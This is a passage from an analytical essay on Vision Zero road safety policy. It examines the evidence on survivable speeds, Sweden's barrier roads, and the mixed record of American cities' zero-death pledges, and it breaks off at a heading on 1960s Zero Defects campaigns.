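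They chose their four speeds assuming that everyone wears a seat belt and drives a well-designed car. In *Proposed Speed Limits for the 2030 Motor Vehicle*, Rizzi, Boström and colleagues later revised the speeds for cars built from 2030 onwards.

| Possible collision | Proposed in 1999 (km/h) | Proposed for 2030 cars (km/h) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Car and pedestrian | 30 | 5–7 where they mix, 40 with clear sight lines |
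| Two cars, side impact at a junction | 50 | 40–60 |
| Two cars, head-on | 70 | 50–80 |
| Neither head-on nor side impact | 100+ | 100+ |

To allow 100 km/h where cars could otherwise meet head-on, an authority must therefore separate the two directions.

No crash data supported the 1999 speeds when they were published, as Rizzi and colleagues acknowledge, and later data suggest that 70 km/h was too high. They cite an American estimate that the risk of serious injury in a head-on collision is 1% if each car hits the other at 28 km/h, 10% at 53 km/h and 50% at 76 km/h. A head-on collision between two cars each travelling at 70 km/h would therefore seriously injure many of the occupants if neither car braked.

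Seven experts, including Tingvall, arrived at the revised speeds through discussion rather than statistical analysis. They expected a 2030 car to protect its occupants in a head-on impact at 60 km/h, and its automatic brakes to remove another 20 km/h before the crash, which gives a limit of 80 km/h. The limit is only 50 km/h for a head-on crash with a lorry, because the lorry is so much heavier that it pushes the car backwards. If both are moving at 30 km/h when they collide, the car's speed changes by about 60 km/h.

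The group considered no collision with a pedestrian acceptable at any speed, because the fall onto the road can itself cause serious injury. Where parked cars hide people who may step out, the group would limit traffic to walking pace, even for cars with automatic brakes. An authority that took zero literally would have to apply this limit on every street with parked cars, which few cities would accept.

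### From average speed to deaths

Survivable speeds describe a single crash. To predict how many people will die on a road when traffic slows down, researchers often use the power model, which Nilsson presented in 1981. If the average speed changes from *V*₀ to *V*₁, the number of fatal crashes changes from *Y*₀ to *Y*₁:

*Y*₁ = *Y*₀ × (*V*₁ / *V*₀)⁴

In Nilsson's model, fatal crashes vary with the fourth power of speed, so a 10% cut in speed would reduce them by about 34% (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The exponent is 3 for fatal and serious crashes together and 2 for all crashes with injuries, so the same cut would reduce those by 27% and 19%. Slower drivers have more time to avoid a crash, and the crashes they still have are less violent.

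Deaths should fall slightly more than fatal crashes, because a slower crash also kills fewer of the people in it. In Nilsson's version, the deaths beyond the first in each crash fall with the eighth power of speed. If a region has 100 fatal crashes and 110 deaths a year, a 10% cut in speed leaves about 66 crashes and 70 deaths, so deaths fall by 36%.

Cars have become much safer since 1981, which might have weakened the relationship between speed and safety. In *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019) tested this using studies from 13 countries whose data came wholly or partly from after 2000. They included only changes in speed limits or enforcement, because speed humps and narrower lanes may also prevent crashes in ways other than lowering speed.

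The average exponent from 18 estimates for deaths was 4.4 assuming that speed has the same effect everywhere, and 5.4 allowing the effect to vary. Fitting a curve across different starting speeds gave an exponent between 5.5 and 6.7.

| Exponent | Fewer deaths if speed falls by 5% | Fewer deaths if speed falls by 10% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4.0 | 19% | 34% |
| 4.4 | 20% | 37% |
| 5.4 | 24% | 43% |
| 6.7 | 29% | 51% |

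The higher exponents depend heavily on a few studies of very fast roads. Those studies imply that slowing traffic from 125 to 95 km/h would almost eliminate deaths, which Elvik and colleagues call implausible. To check whether journals had favoured striking results, they removed seven outlying estimates. The exponent fell only from 4.4 to 4.3, so publication bias probably explains little of the relationship.

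An exponential model fits the data about as well as the power model. In the exponential model, the effect depends on how many kilometres per hour traffic slows by, rather than on the percentage change in speed. The power model with an exponent of 4 predicts 80% fewer deaths whether traffic slows from 90 to 60 km/h or from 30 to 20 km/h. With the coefficient of about 0.08 that Elvik and colleagues estimated, the exponential model predicts a 91% cut in the first case and 55% in the second. *The power model of the relationship between speed and road safety*, an earlier update with 526 estimates from 115 studies, also found smaller effects in towns than on rural roads. An exponent estimated from rural roads may therefore overstate the effect of a lower limit in a city.

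### Barriers instead of motorways

Before 1998, Sweden gradually converted its worst roads for head-on collisions into motorways. The 2+1 road, which has an alternating overtaking lane, also separates the two directions of traffic, using a cable or beam. It fits on many of the 13-metre-wide roads that Sweden already had. Lindberg (2017), in *Vision Zero 20 years*, puts the cost at about 2,000–5,000 kronor per metre, compared with 20,000–90,000 for a motorway. At those rates, 100 million kronor would pay for 20–50 kilometres of 2+1 road or 1–5 kilometres of motorway.

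Barrier roads reduce deaths by up to 80%, according to Craens, Frenken and Meelen in *Mission-oriented innovation policy*. They take the figure from a 2009 article by Roger Johansson, who helped develop Vision Zero. If that figure is right, a motorway on the same route would cost at least four times as much as the barrier and could prevent at most 20 more of every 100 deaths.

Drivers can also hit the barrier itself, so barriers, like roundabouts, look much better to an authority that counts deaths rather than all crashes.

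### Dangerous years and ordinary years

Authorities tend to rebuild places that have recently had many crashes, and some of those places were only unlucky. Part of any later improvement is then a return to normal, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The Norwegian counties may have set their targets after unusually bad years, which would have the same effect.

If 1,000 identical junctions average one injury crash a year each, about 19 of them will have four or more in a given year by chance. Those 19 will have around 80 crashes between them. If the authority rebuilds them, it should expect about 19 crashes the next year even if the rebuilding does nothing, and it could then report a fall of 76%. To avoid crediting the rebuilding with such a fall, researchers compare rebuilt places with similar ones that the authority left alone, or estimate the normal number of crashes using data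 from several years and many sites.

The Swedish road administration chose its first barrier road this way. The stretch, on the E4 north of Gävle, had seen 21 deaths in eight years. But random variation is proportionally smaller over eight years than over one. If the stretch normally had 15 deaths in eight years, it would still have 21 or more about 8% of the time, and the return to normal would look like a 29% fall. For chance alone to produce an 80% fall, the normal number would have to be about four, and a road like that would almost never have 21.

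Craens and colleagues give no comparison group for the 80% figure, so the true effect may be smaller. It is probably still large, because the barrier physically prevents the type of crash that used to kill people on these roads.

### Roundabouts, cameras, lower limits and belts

The evidence for roundabouts in Lindberg's book is weaker. Lars-Erik Andersson, a traffic engineer who worked in Gothenburg in the 1990s, recalls that the city's new, tighter roundabouts substantially reduced serious crashes, though crashes still happened. That is consistent with the physics, but he gives no numbers. The city was also looking for especially dangerous places, so part of the improvement may have been regression to the mean.

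The evidence for speed cameras is stronger. Every camera study that Elvik and colleagues included had corrected for regression to the mean and the long-term trend. Swedish cameras operate only about 10% of the time, because the authorities want drivers to slow down rather than pay fines. If cameras cut average speed on a road by 5%, the estimates above imply 19–29% fewer deaths.

Sweden also lowered the limit from 90 to 80 km/h on 18,000 kilometres of road, according to one county's transport plan. Drivers seldom slow down by the full amount when a limit drops, so the average speed matters more than the posted limit. If average speed falls from 85 to 82 km/h, for example, an exponent of 4.4 gives about 15% fewer deaths.

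Seat belt reminders that sound until the driver buckles up seem to work very well. When researchers observed drivers in Sweden, 82.3% wore a belt in cars without a reminder, compared with 98.9% in cars with one, so the share of unbelted drivers was 94% lower. Some of the difference may come from the drivers, since careful people may be more likely to buy newer and safer cars, but these buyers would have to be very unusual to explain most of it.

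Rizzi and colleagues report that early automatic brakes reduced the risk of running into the vehicle in front by 38%. Most such collisions happen at low speed and cause neck injuries at worst, so these brakes probably saved fewer lives than seat belts did.

### Dividing up the lives saved

Lindberg reports an estimate that Sweden's 4,000 kilometres of barrier road save around 100 lives a year. If barriers prevent 80% of deaths, about 125 people a year would die on these roads without them, or one for every 32 kilometres. That rate seems high but possible, since Sweden put barriers on busy roads with bad safety records.

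Sweden had about 275 fewer road deaths a year in 2017–2019 than in 1997, so barriers might account for a little over a third of the fall. This calculation is rough because traffic grew over those years. Deaths might have risen without any new measures, in which case barriers would account for a smaller share of all the lives saved. The estimate for barriers comes from an anniversary book by ÅF, an engineering consultancy that supports the policy and where Tingvall has worked.

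Dividing the lives saved precisely among roads, vehicles and behaviour would be partly arbitrary, because several measures can prevent the same death. Suppose 100 people a year die on a group of roads, barriers alone would save 80 of them, and safer cars alone would save 50. If the two work independently, together they would save 90. An analyst who counts the barriers first would credit them with 80 lives and the cars with 10, while one who counts the cars first would credit the cars with 50 and the barriers with 40.

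### Where the first barrier road came from

Of Sweden's road measures, the barrier road is the most likely to have come from the zero goal. According to Lindberg, the idea of dividing a road with a barrier dates from at least 1934, but Tingvall's proposal led to its first use anywhere on this kind of road. Tingvall drew his original sketch in 1995, the year he told the minister that the target should be zero.

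A crash near Stockholm that year also influenced Tingvall's thinking. Five young people died when their car slid off a motorway and hit a concrete foundation that the road administration had built for a lamp post. The regional director told Tingvall that he would put back an identical foundation. The driver had caused the crash, and according to Tingvall, removing the foundation would have looked like an admission of guilt.

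The barrier met similar resistance. Opponents predicted that drivers would crash into it and die. In an opinion poll, only 0.3% of Swedes thought that 2+1 roads sounded like a good idea. The National Society for Road Safety, a voluntary organisation, called the trial "horrendous". The director general allowed the trial but told Tingvall that he would lose his job if it failed. When the road opened in June 1998, Tingvall cut the ribbon himself because no minister, governor or regional director had come.

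Some time later, a woman turned round to look at her dog, lost control of her car and hit the barrier instead of the oncoming traffic. She sent the road administration a cake with a card that read, "I would be dead without you." Opinion changed quickly, and the society that had condemned the trial later reported the director general to the police for building barrier roads too slowly.

The story partly supports the zero goal, because the administration had not built such a barrier under its older policy, even though one so cheap that prevents so many deaths would probably have passed a cost-benefit analysis. But the story could also show what one determined official can do. Tingvall had the idea before parliament voted, and he is the main witness to what followed. Parliament's goal gave him a strong argument for the trial, but nobody can know whether he would have succeeded without the goal.

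### A responsibility that hardly became law

The zero goal was expected to change Swedish roads partly by giving system designers a new responsibility for safety. Belin and Tillgren, in *Vision Zero. How a Policy Innovation is Dashed by Interest Conflicts*, followed the government's attempts between 1997 and 2009 to make that responsibility law. In theory, a legal duty would lead designers to make roads safer, which would reduce deaths.

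In 2000, an official inquiry proposed a law covering all system designers, but the Swedish government never enacted it. Later inquiries suggested starting with the national roads (2006) or with everyone who manages a public road or street (2008), but these proposals also failed. A European Union directive that Sweden had opposed finally led to a law. It obliged the state to prevent serious injuries on the trans-European road network, which makes up about 20% of Sweden's national roads and carries 62% of the traffic.

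Most of the bodies the government consulted wanted the law to cover more roads. The government refused, because it feared high costs and more bureaucracy. The road administration, which manages more roads than anyone else in Sweden, had called the cost estimates too vague. The only other legal duty introduced by 2009 required government agencies to choose cars that met high safety and environmental standards, with alcohol interlocks where possible.

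Belin and Tillgren attribute the failure to how the proposals distributed costs and benefits. A duty on all system designers would have spread the cost across society, but as the proposals narrowed to road managers, the cost would have fallen on a few organised bodies with good reason to resist. The benefits would have gone to all road users, who were not organised.

Swedish road deaths fell fastest between 2000 and 2010, almost entirely before the new law, so a legal duty cannot explain that fall. The government relied on money and persuasion instead. Belin and Tillgren identified twelve initiatives to influence system designers, and spending on targeted safety measures on national roads clearly rose. The zero goal may have helped secure that money, but Belin and Tillgren did not test whether it did, or whether the initiatives changed what designers built.

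### What county planners wrote

Sweden's counties plan part of the road network, and their plans show little sign of the zero goal. Värnild, Johansson and Tillgren studied ten of the 21 county plans for 2014–2025 in *National Road Safety Policy in Sweden as Reflected in Plans*. They chose counties that had set aside money for safety on both state and municipal roads, so the others probably paid even less attention to safety.

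Only five of the ten plans mention Vision Zero. Three report how many people died on the county's roads, and one reports serious injuries. It is hard for a county to treat each death as a failure that must not happen again if it doesn't know where people die.

The researchers also sorted 637 passages that justified road projects according to ten national transport aims, often counting a passage under more than one. Road safety made up 14% of the 1,541 reasons, accessibility 29%, and public transport, walking and cycling another 18%. Planners cited accessibility aims alone in 338 passages, but safety, the environment or health alone in only 21.

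These counts measure what planners wrote, which may differ from what their projects achieve. One county wanted to turn a narrow road into a 2+1 road with a barrier and a limit of 100 km/h, partly for safety and partly for better traffic flow. The barrier would save lives whatever the planners' main reason for building it. The counties also controlled only about 12% of state transport investment, so the national administration could pursue the zero goal even if they did not. Värnild and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the national goal gave the counties little guidance, because nobody had translated it into targets for each county.

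### The number and the design principle

In 14 interviews, Craens and colleagues asked people who had worked on Vision Zero why it had succeeded. The large majority said the most important factor was the design principle that roads should prevent mistakes from becoming fatal. Many also mentioned the ethical argument. Only some emphasised the ambition of aiming for zero, which they thought had pushed people to do more than they normally would.

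Interviews with insiders are weak evidence that the policy worked, since the interviewees had reason to think well of it. But most gave more credit to the principle than to the number, which is notable because they had no obvious reason to play the number down. Craens and colleagues also report that Volvo and Saab intensified their safety programmes a few years after 1997. The policy may have contributed, since the timing fits and the state encouraged carmakers by buying safer cars, but competition between manufacturers could also explain the change.

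Several of the measures are older than the zero goal. According to the campaign site 30kmh.eu, Swedish towns could introduce 30 km/h limits from 1972, though the limits spread much faster after 1998, when municipalities gained the power to decide for themselves. In 1991, a Swedish study examined roadside moose fences, which reduce collisions with moose by up to 80%. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme that later rewarded cars for having seat-belt reminders, began in 1996. Sweden led its creation with the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, neither of which had a national zero goal.

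The Dutch went furthest in adopting Sweden's reasoning without its zero target. According to the European Commission, their updated Sustainable Safety policy sets maximum speeds that follow those of Tingvall and Haworth. A government can therefore design its roads around what the human body can survive without setting a goal of zero deaths.

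## Vision Zero in American cities and the rise in pedestrian deaths

Unlike the Dutch, many American cities adopted Sweden's number and, in practice, rather less of its design principle.

In 2012, Chicago promised to eliminate traffic deaths, though it did not call this Vision Zero until 2017. New York adopted the policy by name in January 2014, and San Francisco followed in February. Both promised zero deaths by 2024, according to CTPS, the transport planning staff of the Boston region. In January 2016, ten cities announced their own plans (Evenson et al., 2023). By early 2020, 68 American cities had made a pledge, according to *U.S. Vision Zero Cities* (Ferenchak, 2023).

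Sweden never set a date for reaching zero, but American cities usually did, typically 5–15 years ahead. The death counts below come from federal crash records.

| City | Zero promised by | Deaths per year, 2008–2012 | Deaths per year, 2018–2022 | Change in deaths per inhabitant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fremont | 2020 | 8 | 11 | +22% |
| New York | 2024 | 275 | 227 | −24% |
| San Francisco | 2024 | 33 | 35 | −3% |
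| Washington | 2024 | 26 | 33 | +10% |
| Los Angeles | 2025 | 247 | 310 | +22% |
| Austin | 2025 | 61 | 99 | +33% |
| Portland | 2025 | 28 | 53 | +69% |
| Boston | 2030 | 21 | 21 | −9% |
| Denver | 2030 | 38 | 63 | +38% |
| Philadelphia | 2030 | 94 | 127 | +28% |
| Seattle | 2030 | 25 | 32 | +4% |
| Milwaukee | 2037 | 39 | 72 | +88% |

(Milwaukee made its pledge only in 2022, so its figures mostly describe the years before.)

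Every city whose Vision Zero deadline has passed missed it. The deadlines were unrealistic. New York had 299 road deaths in 2013 and would have had to cut them by about 40% every year to get down to one by 2024. No country in the International Transport Forum's figures averaged even an 8% annual cut over a decade. New York City's *Vision Zero Reimagined* (2026) sets out a plan to eliminate deaths and serious injuries over the next ten years, which moves the deadline from 2024 to about 2036.

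### The national rise

American cities made their Vision Zero pledges while pedestrian deaths were rising nationwide. Deaths fell to a low of about 4,100 in 2009 and then rose in most years. *Awareness of Vision Zero among United States' road safety professionals* (Evenson, LaJeunesse and Heiny, 2018) reports 5,376 deaths in 2015, 9.5% more than the year before. Bloomberg's *New York City just had its safest-ever year for pedestrians* reports that about 7,500 pedestrians died in 2022, a four-decade high, and that 2023 was only slightly better. The 2022 total was more than 80% above the 2009 low.

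Total road deaths have been falling since 2022. Overdrive's *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025* (2026) reports federal figures of 41,025 deaths in 2023, 39,254 in 2024 and an early estimate of 36,640 for 2025. Americans also drove slightly more in 2025, so the rate fell to 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, the second-lowest on record after 1.08 in 2014.

Large cities did worse than the rest of the country for most of this time. Between 2008–2012 and 2018–2022, the yearly traffic death rate in the 100 largest cities rose by 33%, from 7.0 to 9.3 per 100,000 people. Elsewhere it rose by 5%, though from a higher level. Most of those killed in large cities were still in cars, but the share on foot grew from 27% to 32%.

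Judging a city's record requires comparing it with the national trend. A city where pedestrian deaths stayed level in the 2010s, as they rose nationally, did better than most. If a city's deaths have fallen since 2022, it may only have followed the national decline.

### Contrasting cities

Chance matters more in a city than in a country because the counts are smaller. The last column below divides each change by the square root of the sum of the two counts, the same test applied to Sweden's yearly deaths.

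| City | Years | Deaths | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| New York | 2013 and 2018 | 299 to 200 | −4.4 |
| New York, pedestrians only | 2023 and 2024 | 101 to 119 | +1.2 |
| Philadelphia | 2024 and 2025 | about 120 to 89 | −2.1 |
| Milwaukee | 2022 and 2025 | 77 to 57 | −1.7 |
| Denver | 2021 and 2025 | 84 to 93 | +0.7 |

New York's early improvement was far too large to be chance, although it is measured from 2013, a somewhat bad year. The city has made little or no progress since then. *Mayor Mamdani Unveils Vision Zero Reimagined to Make Streets Safer* (2026), released by the NYC Mayor's Office in September, put the fall in deaths since before the launch at 30%. If that counts from 2013, the fall was already larger in 2018, at 33%. Leah Shahum, director of the campaign group Vision Zero Network, told Route Fifty in *A decade in, pedestrian deaths dip under Vision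 Zero* (2024) that the gains had waned after a change of mayor and the pandemic. Planetizen reports that New York's pedestrian deaths rose from 101 in 2023, the fewest in 115 years of records, to 119 in 2024, but an increase of that size could easily be chance.

Philadelphia had 89 deaths in 2025, 26% fewer than the year before, according to PhillyVoice (2026). That is a fall of 2.1 standard deviations, and a change that large would happen by chance about 3% of the time in a single city chosen in advance. Among all 68 pledging cities, about two would see such a change from one year to the next even if nothing had changed on their streets. Deaths also fell by 6.7% nationally in 2025, and after allowing for that, Philadelphia's fall is only about 1.6 standard deviations. Serious injuries in the city rose from 362 to 381, which chance could easily explain. The programme's manager suggested that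 some crashes that would once have killed people now injure them instead, but the figures are too small to confirm this.

Jannene (2026) reports in *Early Data Shows Mayor's 'Vision Zero' Traffic Deaths Plan Is Working* that Milwaukee's mayor credited coordinated action for the fall in traffic deaths from 77 to 57. However, he measured the fall from the worst year, so part of it is probably regression to the mean. The total is still well above the 2008–2012 average of 39 deaths a year.

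Denver had a record 93 road deaths in 2025, according to the local news site Denverite. The increase from the previous record, 84 in 2021, is small enough to ignore. It is more worrying that the 2025 figure is about three standard deviations above the 2018–2022 average of 63. When a council member asked why deaths had risen, the transport department could not name a reason.

Deaths in Los Angeles also rose by more than chance can explain. The city had 1,233 in the five years to 2012 and 1,548 in the five years to 2022, a difference of six standard deviations. San Francisco's deaths hardly changed between those periods, but Streetsblog San Francisco reported in August 2026 that the city's transport agency was counting more severe crashes than in 2014.

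Boston's record is better. Fatal crashes have fallen by 25% since 2015 and crashes with injuries by about 20%, according to the Beacon Hill Times. Boston has only around 20 deaths a year, so a 25% difference between two years could be chance, but the drop of about 860 injury crashes a year is too large to be explained that way. Pedestrian deaths trended down from 2017 to 2023 but began rising again in 2024.

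Hoboken, a small city across the river from Manhattan, has come closest to the goal. In Streetsblog USA's *Where Cities Are Investing, Vision Zero Is Working* (2025), Shahum says it has gone eight years without a traffic death. Hoboken has about 60,000 people. At New York's death rate, a city that size would have about 12 deaths in eight years, and the chance of having none would be less than one in 100,000. If the claim is right, Hoboken is much safer than New York. But the claim comes from an advocate, and few American cities are as compact or have so few fast roads.

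Shorter runs without a fatal crash are weaker evidence. Streetsblog USA also cites a Boston suburb that has had none since 2022. A town that averages one fatal crash a year would go three and a half years without one about 3% of the time, and dozens of towns have made the Vision Zero pledge, so chance alone could produce such a run in one of them.

### Pledging cities against the others

Ferenchak used federal data for 2007 to 2019 to compare fatal crashes in 18 cities before and after each made a Vision Zero pledge. All 18 had pledged by 2016. Fatal crashes rose in 15 cities, significantly in five of them, and fell significantly only in New York and Chicago. Fatal pedestrian crashes rose significantly in ten cities and fell significantly only in New York.

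These results are disappointing for anyone who expected cities to approach zero deaths, but they can't show whether the pledges helped, because Ferenchak had no comparison group. Deaths in Portland might have risen even faster without its pledge. Rebuilding streets also takes time. In seven of the cities, the death rate rose after the pledge and began to fall in 2017 or 2018, which could be a delayed effect. The national rate followed a somewhat similar path, though most of these cities improved faster. In Chicago, the rate fell immediately after the pledge and then rose for four years.

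Federal records for the 100 largest cities allow a fairer comparison of the 17 that made a pledge between 2012 and 2016 with the 83 that did not.

| Cities | Deaths per 100,000 a year, 2008–2012 | Deaths per 100,000 a year, 2018–2022 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 17 with an early pledge | 5.1 | 5.9 | +15% |
| The same group without New York | 5.9 | 7.4 | +26% |
| 83 without an early pledge | 8.4 | 11.7 | +40% |

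The pledging cities did better, even with New York excluded. But they were safer to begin with, and many were denser or richer than the rest. In a regression that adjusts for density, income and the number of car commuters, the death rate rose by 2.0 per 100,000 in the pledging cities and by 3.2 in the others. If pledges had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large about 11% of the time. Two five-year averages also cannot show whether the two groups' death rates were already diverging before 2012.

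Of the 17 cities, only New York, Boston and San Francisco had a lower death rate in the later period. Some of the largest falls happened in cities with no early pledge, including Henderson, Nevada (−41%) and Santa Clarita, California (−38%), though each had only about ten deaths a year.

A modest benefit from pledging is plausible, but the comparison cannot establish it. Like the Norwegian counties with their targets, cities chose whether to pledge, and those that did might have acted anyway.

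The evidence for New York is stronger. In *Major Traffic Safety Reform and Road Traffic Injuries among Low-Income New York*, Dragan followed people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans with low incomes, from 2009 to 2021. She used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change in injuries in New York with the change in nearby counties that had no such reform. For example, if injuries fall by 30 per 100,000 in the city and rise by 10 per 100,000 in the nearby counties, the estimated effect of the policy is a reduction of 40 per 100,000.

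Dragan estimates that Vision Zero reduced traffic injuries among these New Yorkers by 20–30%, or about 78 a year for every 100,000 people (95% confidence interval: 58 to 97). The reduction was larger among Black New Yorkers, at 30–50%. The interval is narrow because the data cover more than 65 million person-years, but a large sample does not rule out other differences between the city and its suburbs, such as the spread of bicycle sharing and ride-hailing apps in the same years. She also found that the improvement seemed to disappear during the pandemic, and suggested that the police writing fewer tickets might be the reason.

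### What happened on the streets cities changed

Evaluations of particular streets give better evidence of what caused a change in deaths, if they account for how the city chose those streets. In 2015, New York gave priority to about a third of its road segments, where roughly 70% of pedestrian deaths had occurred in 2009–2013. Pedestrian deaths on those segments fell by 27%, from an average of 99 a year beforehand to 72 in 2016, while deaths on all other roads rose by 20%.

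It is hard to see how making priority roads safer could have caused deaths elsewhere. In *A Hierarchical Bayes Approach to Adjust for Selection Bias in Before-After Analyses*, Auerbach, Eshleman and Trangucci (2017) took the fall in deaths on priority roads and the rise on other roads as a sign of regression to the mean, since the city had picked roads whose death counts were high partly by chance and left out others whose counts were low partly by chance. They used data from 12 cities on speed limits, weather, lighting, surroundings and other conditions to estimate how many deaths each type of road would normally have. Measured against that benchmark, deaths on the priority roads fell by about 18%, two-thirds of the apparent effect. This would mean that the strategy prevented about 16 deaths in 2016 instead of 27.

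The estimate is very uncertain. Its 90% interval runs from 1% to 40%, and the model gives a 4% chance that the policy had no effect or made matters worse. It also depends on the method, since a simpler correction using only the number of deaths on each road produced an estimated 38% increase in deaths. Auerbach and colleagues had good grounds for rejecting that result, because it treated quiet side streets and busy avenues as equally dangerous. But they preferred their own estimate partly because it agreed with earlier research, so it is not wholly independent support for that research.

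Boston compared the streets it changed with streets it had not changed.

| Boston projects | Measure | Change on treated streets | Change on comparison streets | Difference due to the project, if the streets are comparable |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 52 projects narrowing lanes or roadways | Pedestrian injury crashes | −49% | −33% | −23% |
| 11 neighbourhood traffic-calming projects | All injury crashes | −45% | −18% | −33% |

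Pedestrian injury crashes on the narrowed roads fell from 230 to 118. If they had fallen only as much as on the comparison streets, there would have been about 154, so the projects may have prevented about 36 crashes, or about a third of the fall. Regression to the mean may inflate even that estimate if the comparison streets had a more ordinary crash record. The traffic-calming projects, which used speed humps, raised crossings and wider pavements at corners, seem to have worked at least as well as the narrowing.

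The New York City Council evaluated nine kinds of street treatment at junctions that the city had changed between 2015 and 2021. Treatments that physically slow drivers were the most effective. Pedestrian casualties fell by 27% where the city had changed the layout to slow turning drivers, and by 21% in neighbourhood slow zones.

Lowering speed limits costs less than rebuilding streets. New York reduced its default limit from 30 to 25 mph in 2014. Drivers usually slow by only 1–2 mph for every 5 mph cut from the limit, according to federal guidance that Auerbach and colleagues cite. If drivers slowed from 30 to 28 mph, the power model predicts 24% fewer fatal crashes (using an exponent of 4) and 13% fewer injury crashes.

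*Vision Zero and Traffic Injury Prevention in New York City*, a set of research slides, reports a much larger effect. Streets where the speed limit changed had 36% fewer casualties and collisions than expected from the comparison streets. Under the power model, average speed would have to drop by 20% to reduce injury crashes that much. Either New Yorkers slowed down far more than drivers usually do, or something else also made those streets safer.

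Redesigning a road can change speeds by nearly that amount. In 2023, Milwaukee removed traffic lanes from Lapham Boulevard, in front of a high school, and added protected bicycle lanes. The median speed fell by 17% and the number of drivers over the limit by nearly 70%, according to Jannene. Crashes with injuries fell by almost half in the following year. The city reported no comparison street and only one year of crash data, so the speed data are better evidence than the crash count.

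### Explaining the rise in deaths

Something must have changed after 2009 for pedestrian deaths to rise so much. Wide roads and several other conditions often blamed for the rise existed long before then, so they cannot have started it by themselves, though they can make a new danger worse or stop a city from dealing with it.

New York's officials describe larger vehicles as a growing risk and say they account for a disproportionate share of pedestrian deaths, but give no figure. The height of the vehicle's front probably matters more than its weight. Even a small car weighs about 20 times as much as a pedestrian, so extra weight makes little difference to the person hit, but a tall bonnet strikes the chest or head and hides a child from the driver.

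Vehicle size could explain why the danger grew faster for pedestrians than for people in cars. It explains less well where and when deaths increased, because people also drive large vehicles in high-income neighbourhoods and during the day. In the 100 largest cities, the death rate rose by 48% in low-income neighbourhoods and by only 10% in high-income ones. Deaths between 6 p.m. and midnight rose by 64–70%, compared with 45% over the whole day.

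**Less traffic enforcement** fits that pattern better, since drivers can speed more easily on emptier evening roads. In 2025 interviews, traffic safety staff in seven large cities with high death rates all described speeding or disregard for traffic rules as a problem, and nearly all linked it to weaker enforcement. Some said police forces had too few officers or had stopped chasing drivers who fled. Staff in seven cities with low death rates mentioned reckless driving much less often, and several praised speed cameras.

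These interviewees knew how their cities had fared and were looking for reasons, so their accounts are suggestive at best. If enforcement collapsed mainly in 2020, that would not explain why pedestrian deaths had already risen by about 30% between 2009 and 2015. Dragan's finding that New York's gains disappeared in 2020–2021 is consistent with the enforcement explanation, but the pandemic changed much else about traffic. Ferenchak found that cities whose plans used the word "enforcement" more often had worse results for pedestrians. But counting words in a plan is a poor measure of policing, and cities with more reckless drivers may have written more about them.

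Most of these deaths occur on wide arterial roads, the multi-lane streets that carry fast traffic through American cities. Deaths on them rose by 92% between 2008–2012 and 2018–2022. The roads themselves hardly changed, so they probably amplified the effects of other changes. A driver who decides to speed can go much faster on a straight seven-lane road than on a narrow street with parked cars. This would also help explain why dense cities did better. Ferenchak found that death rates rose most where more people drove to work alone, a share that ranged from 23% in New York to 79% in San Antonio.

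State control limits what cities can do about the national rise in pedestrian deaths, though it cannot explain that rise. States own many of the deadliest roads in cities. Philadelphia tested bicycle lanes protected by parked cars on some state-owned roads, and officials say that speeding and crashes fell, but the city cannot add more until the state legislature changes the law. New York needed new state laws before it could lower speed limits to 15 mph near schools or act against drivers with many speeding violations. Denver, by contrast, has been slow with a programme of its own. It has spent a year and a half consulting residents about fixed speed cameras on two of its deadliest roads, and meanwhile relies on cameras in vans.

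Cancelled projects are the most direct evidence that cities did not carry out their plans. Denver's transport department withdrew its final plan to narrow Alameda Avenue, one of the two roads due to get cameras. A member of the city's advisory board resigned in protest, listing other projects that he believed the department had weakened at the last minute because it listened to a minority. The city now intends to test the original Alameda design on a smaller scale. In New York, the new mayor restarted several stalled redesigns in 2026, including one on McGuinness Boulevard in Brooklyn, and blamed "well-connected interests with deep pockets" for the delay. Transportation Alternatives, which campaigns for such projects, argues in *Five Lessons for the 10-Year Anniversary of Vision Zero* that New York failed to extend its successful projects to the rest of the city. The city's own figures also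 show that progress stopped.

Reckless driving on roads that permit high speeds seems the most likely reason deaths rose so unevenly, with larger vehicles adding to the danger for pedestrians. The evidence is too weak to say how much each contributed. State law and local opposition explain why cities with a zero goal did so little to stop the rise.

### Did the goal fail, or did cities not carry it out?

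Most cities announced the goal but did not act on a scale that could have met it. Shahum writes that too many places make a commitment and draw up a plan "without following through with action". *Traffic Deaths Are Preventable*, a newsletter article that summarises a 2025 *Washington Post* investigation, describes the same failure in city after city. New York did more than most, and its deaths fell while the national number rose.

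However, this explanation can become an excuse. If advocates count a city as committed only when its deaths fall, no city's record can count against Vision Zero. And if a mayor promises zero deaths and then cancels the road projects, the promise has failed even though the measures have not. Many of these pledges did poorly by Edvardsson and Hansson's test, which is whether having a goal helps to achieve it.

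A city's death count cannot show whether its street redesigns work. Suppose a city with 60 deaths a year rebuilds the streets where a tenth of them occur, and deaths on those streets fall by 25%, roughly the reduction in pedestrian injuries that Boston's narrowing projects achieved. That prevents 1.5 deaths a year, too few to notice when the city's count varies by about eight from year to year by chance. The figures would look the same if the city had rebuilt nothing, or if it had rebuilt every street with measures that don't work.

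To judge whether Vision Zero pledges worked, researchers would need a yearly record of what each city did, starting several years before any pledge and including cities that never made one. The record would cover how many miles of dangerous road the city rebuilt, how fast people drove, how many cameras it used and tickets it issued, how much it spent on safety, and which projects it cancelled. If pledging cities did no more than similar cities without a pledge, the pledge did not change what cities did. If they did more but deaths fell no faster, the measures failed. If they did more and deaths fell most in the cities that did the most, the goal worked, even if no city reached zero.

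Cities that care about safety are more likely to pledge, which would still bias a comparison between cities that pledged and cities that did not. Researchers could reduce this bias by studying close elections between a candidate who promised Vision Zero and one who did not. Cities where either candidate won by a few hundred votes should be much alike, so a later difference in road building would probably come from the winner's policy. The difference might still reflect the winner's other beliefs, but it would be better evidence than the simpler comparison.

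If American cities had fully implemented the measures they have evaluated, they would have saved many lives, but no large city would have reached zero deaths by its target date of 2024 or 2025. Even if a city made every street 25–33% safer, as the Boston projects suggest is possible, most of its traffic deaths would still occur.

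## The Zero Defects campaigns of the 1960s and Deming's criticism

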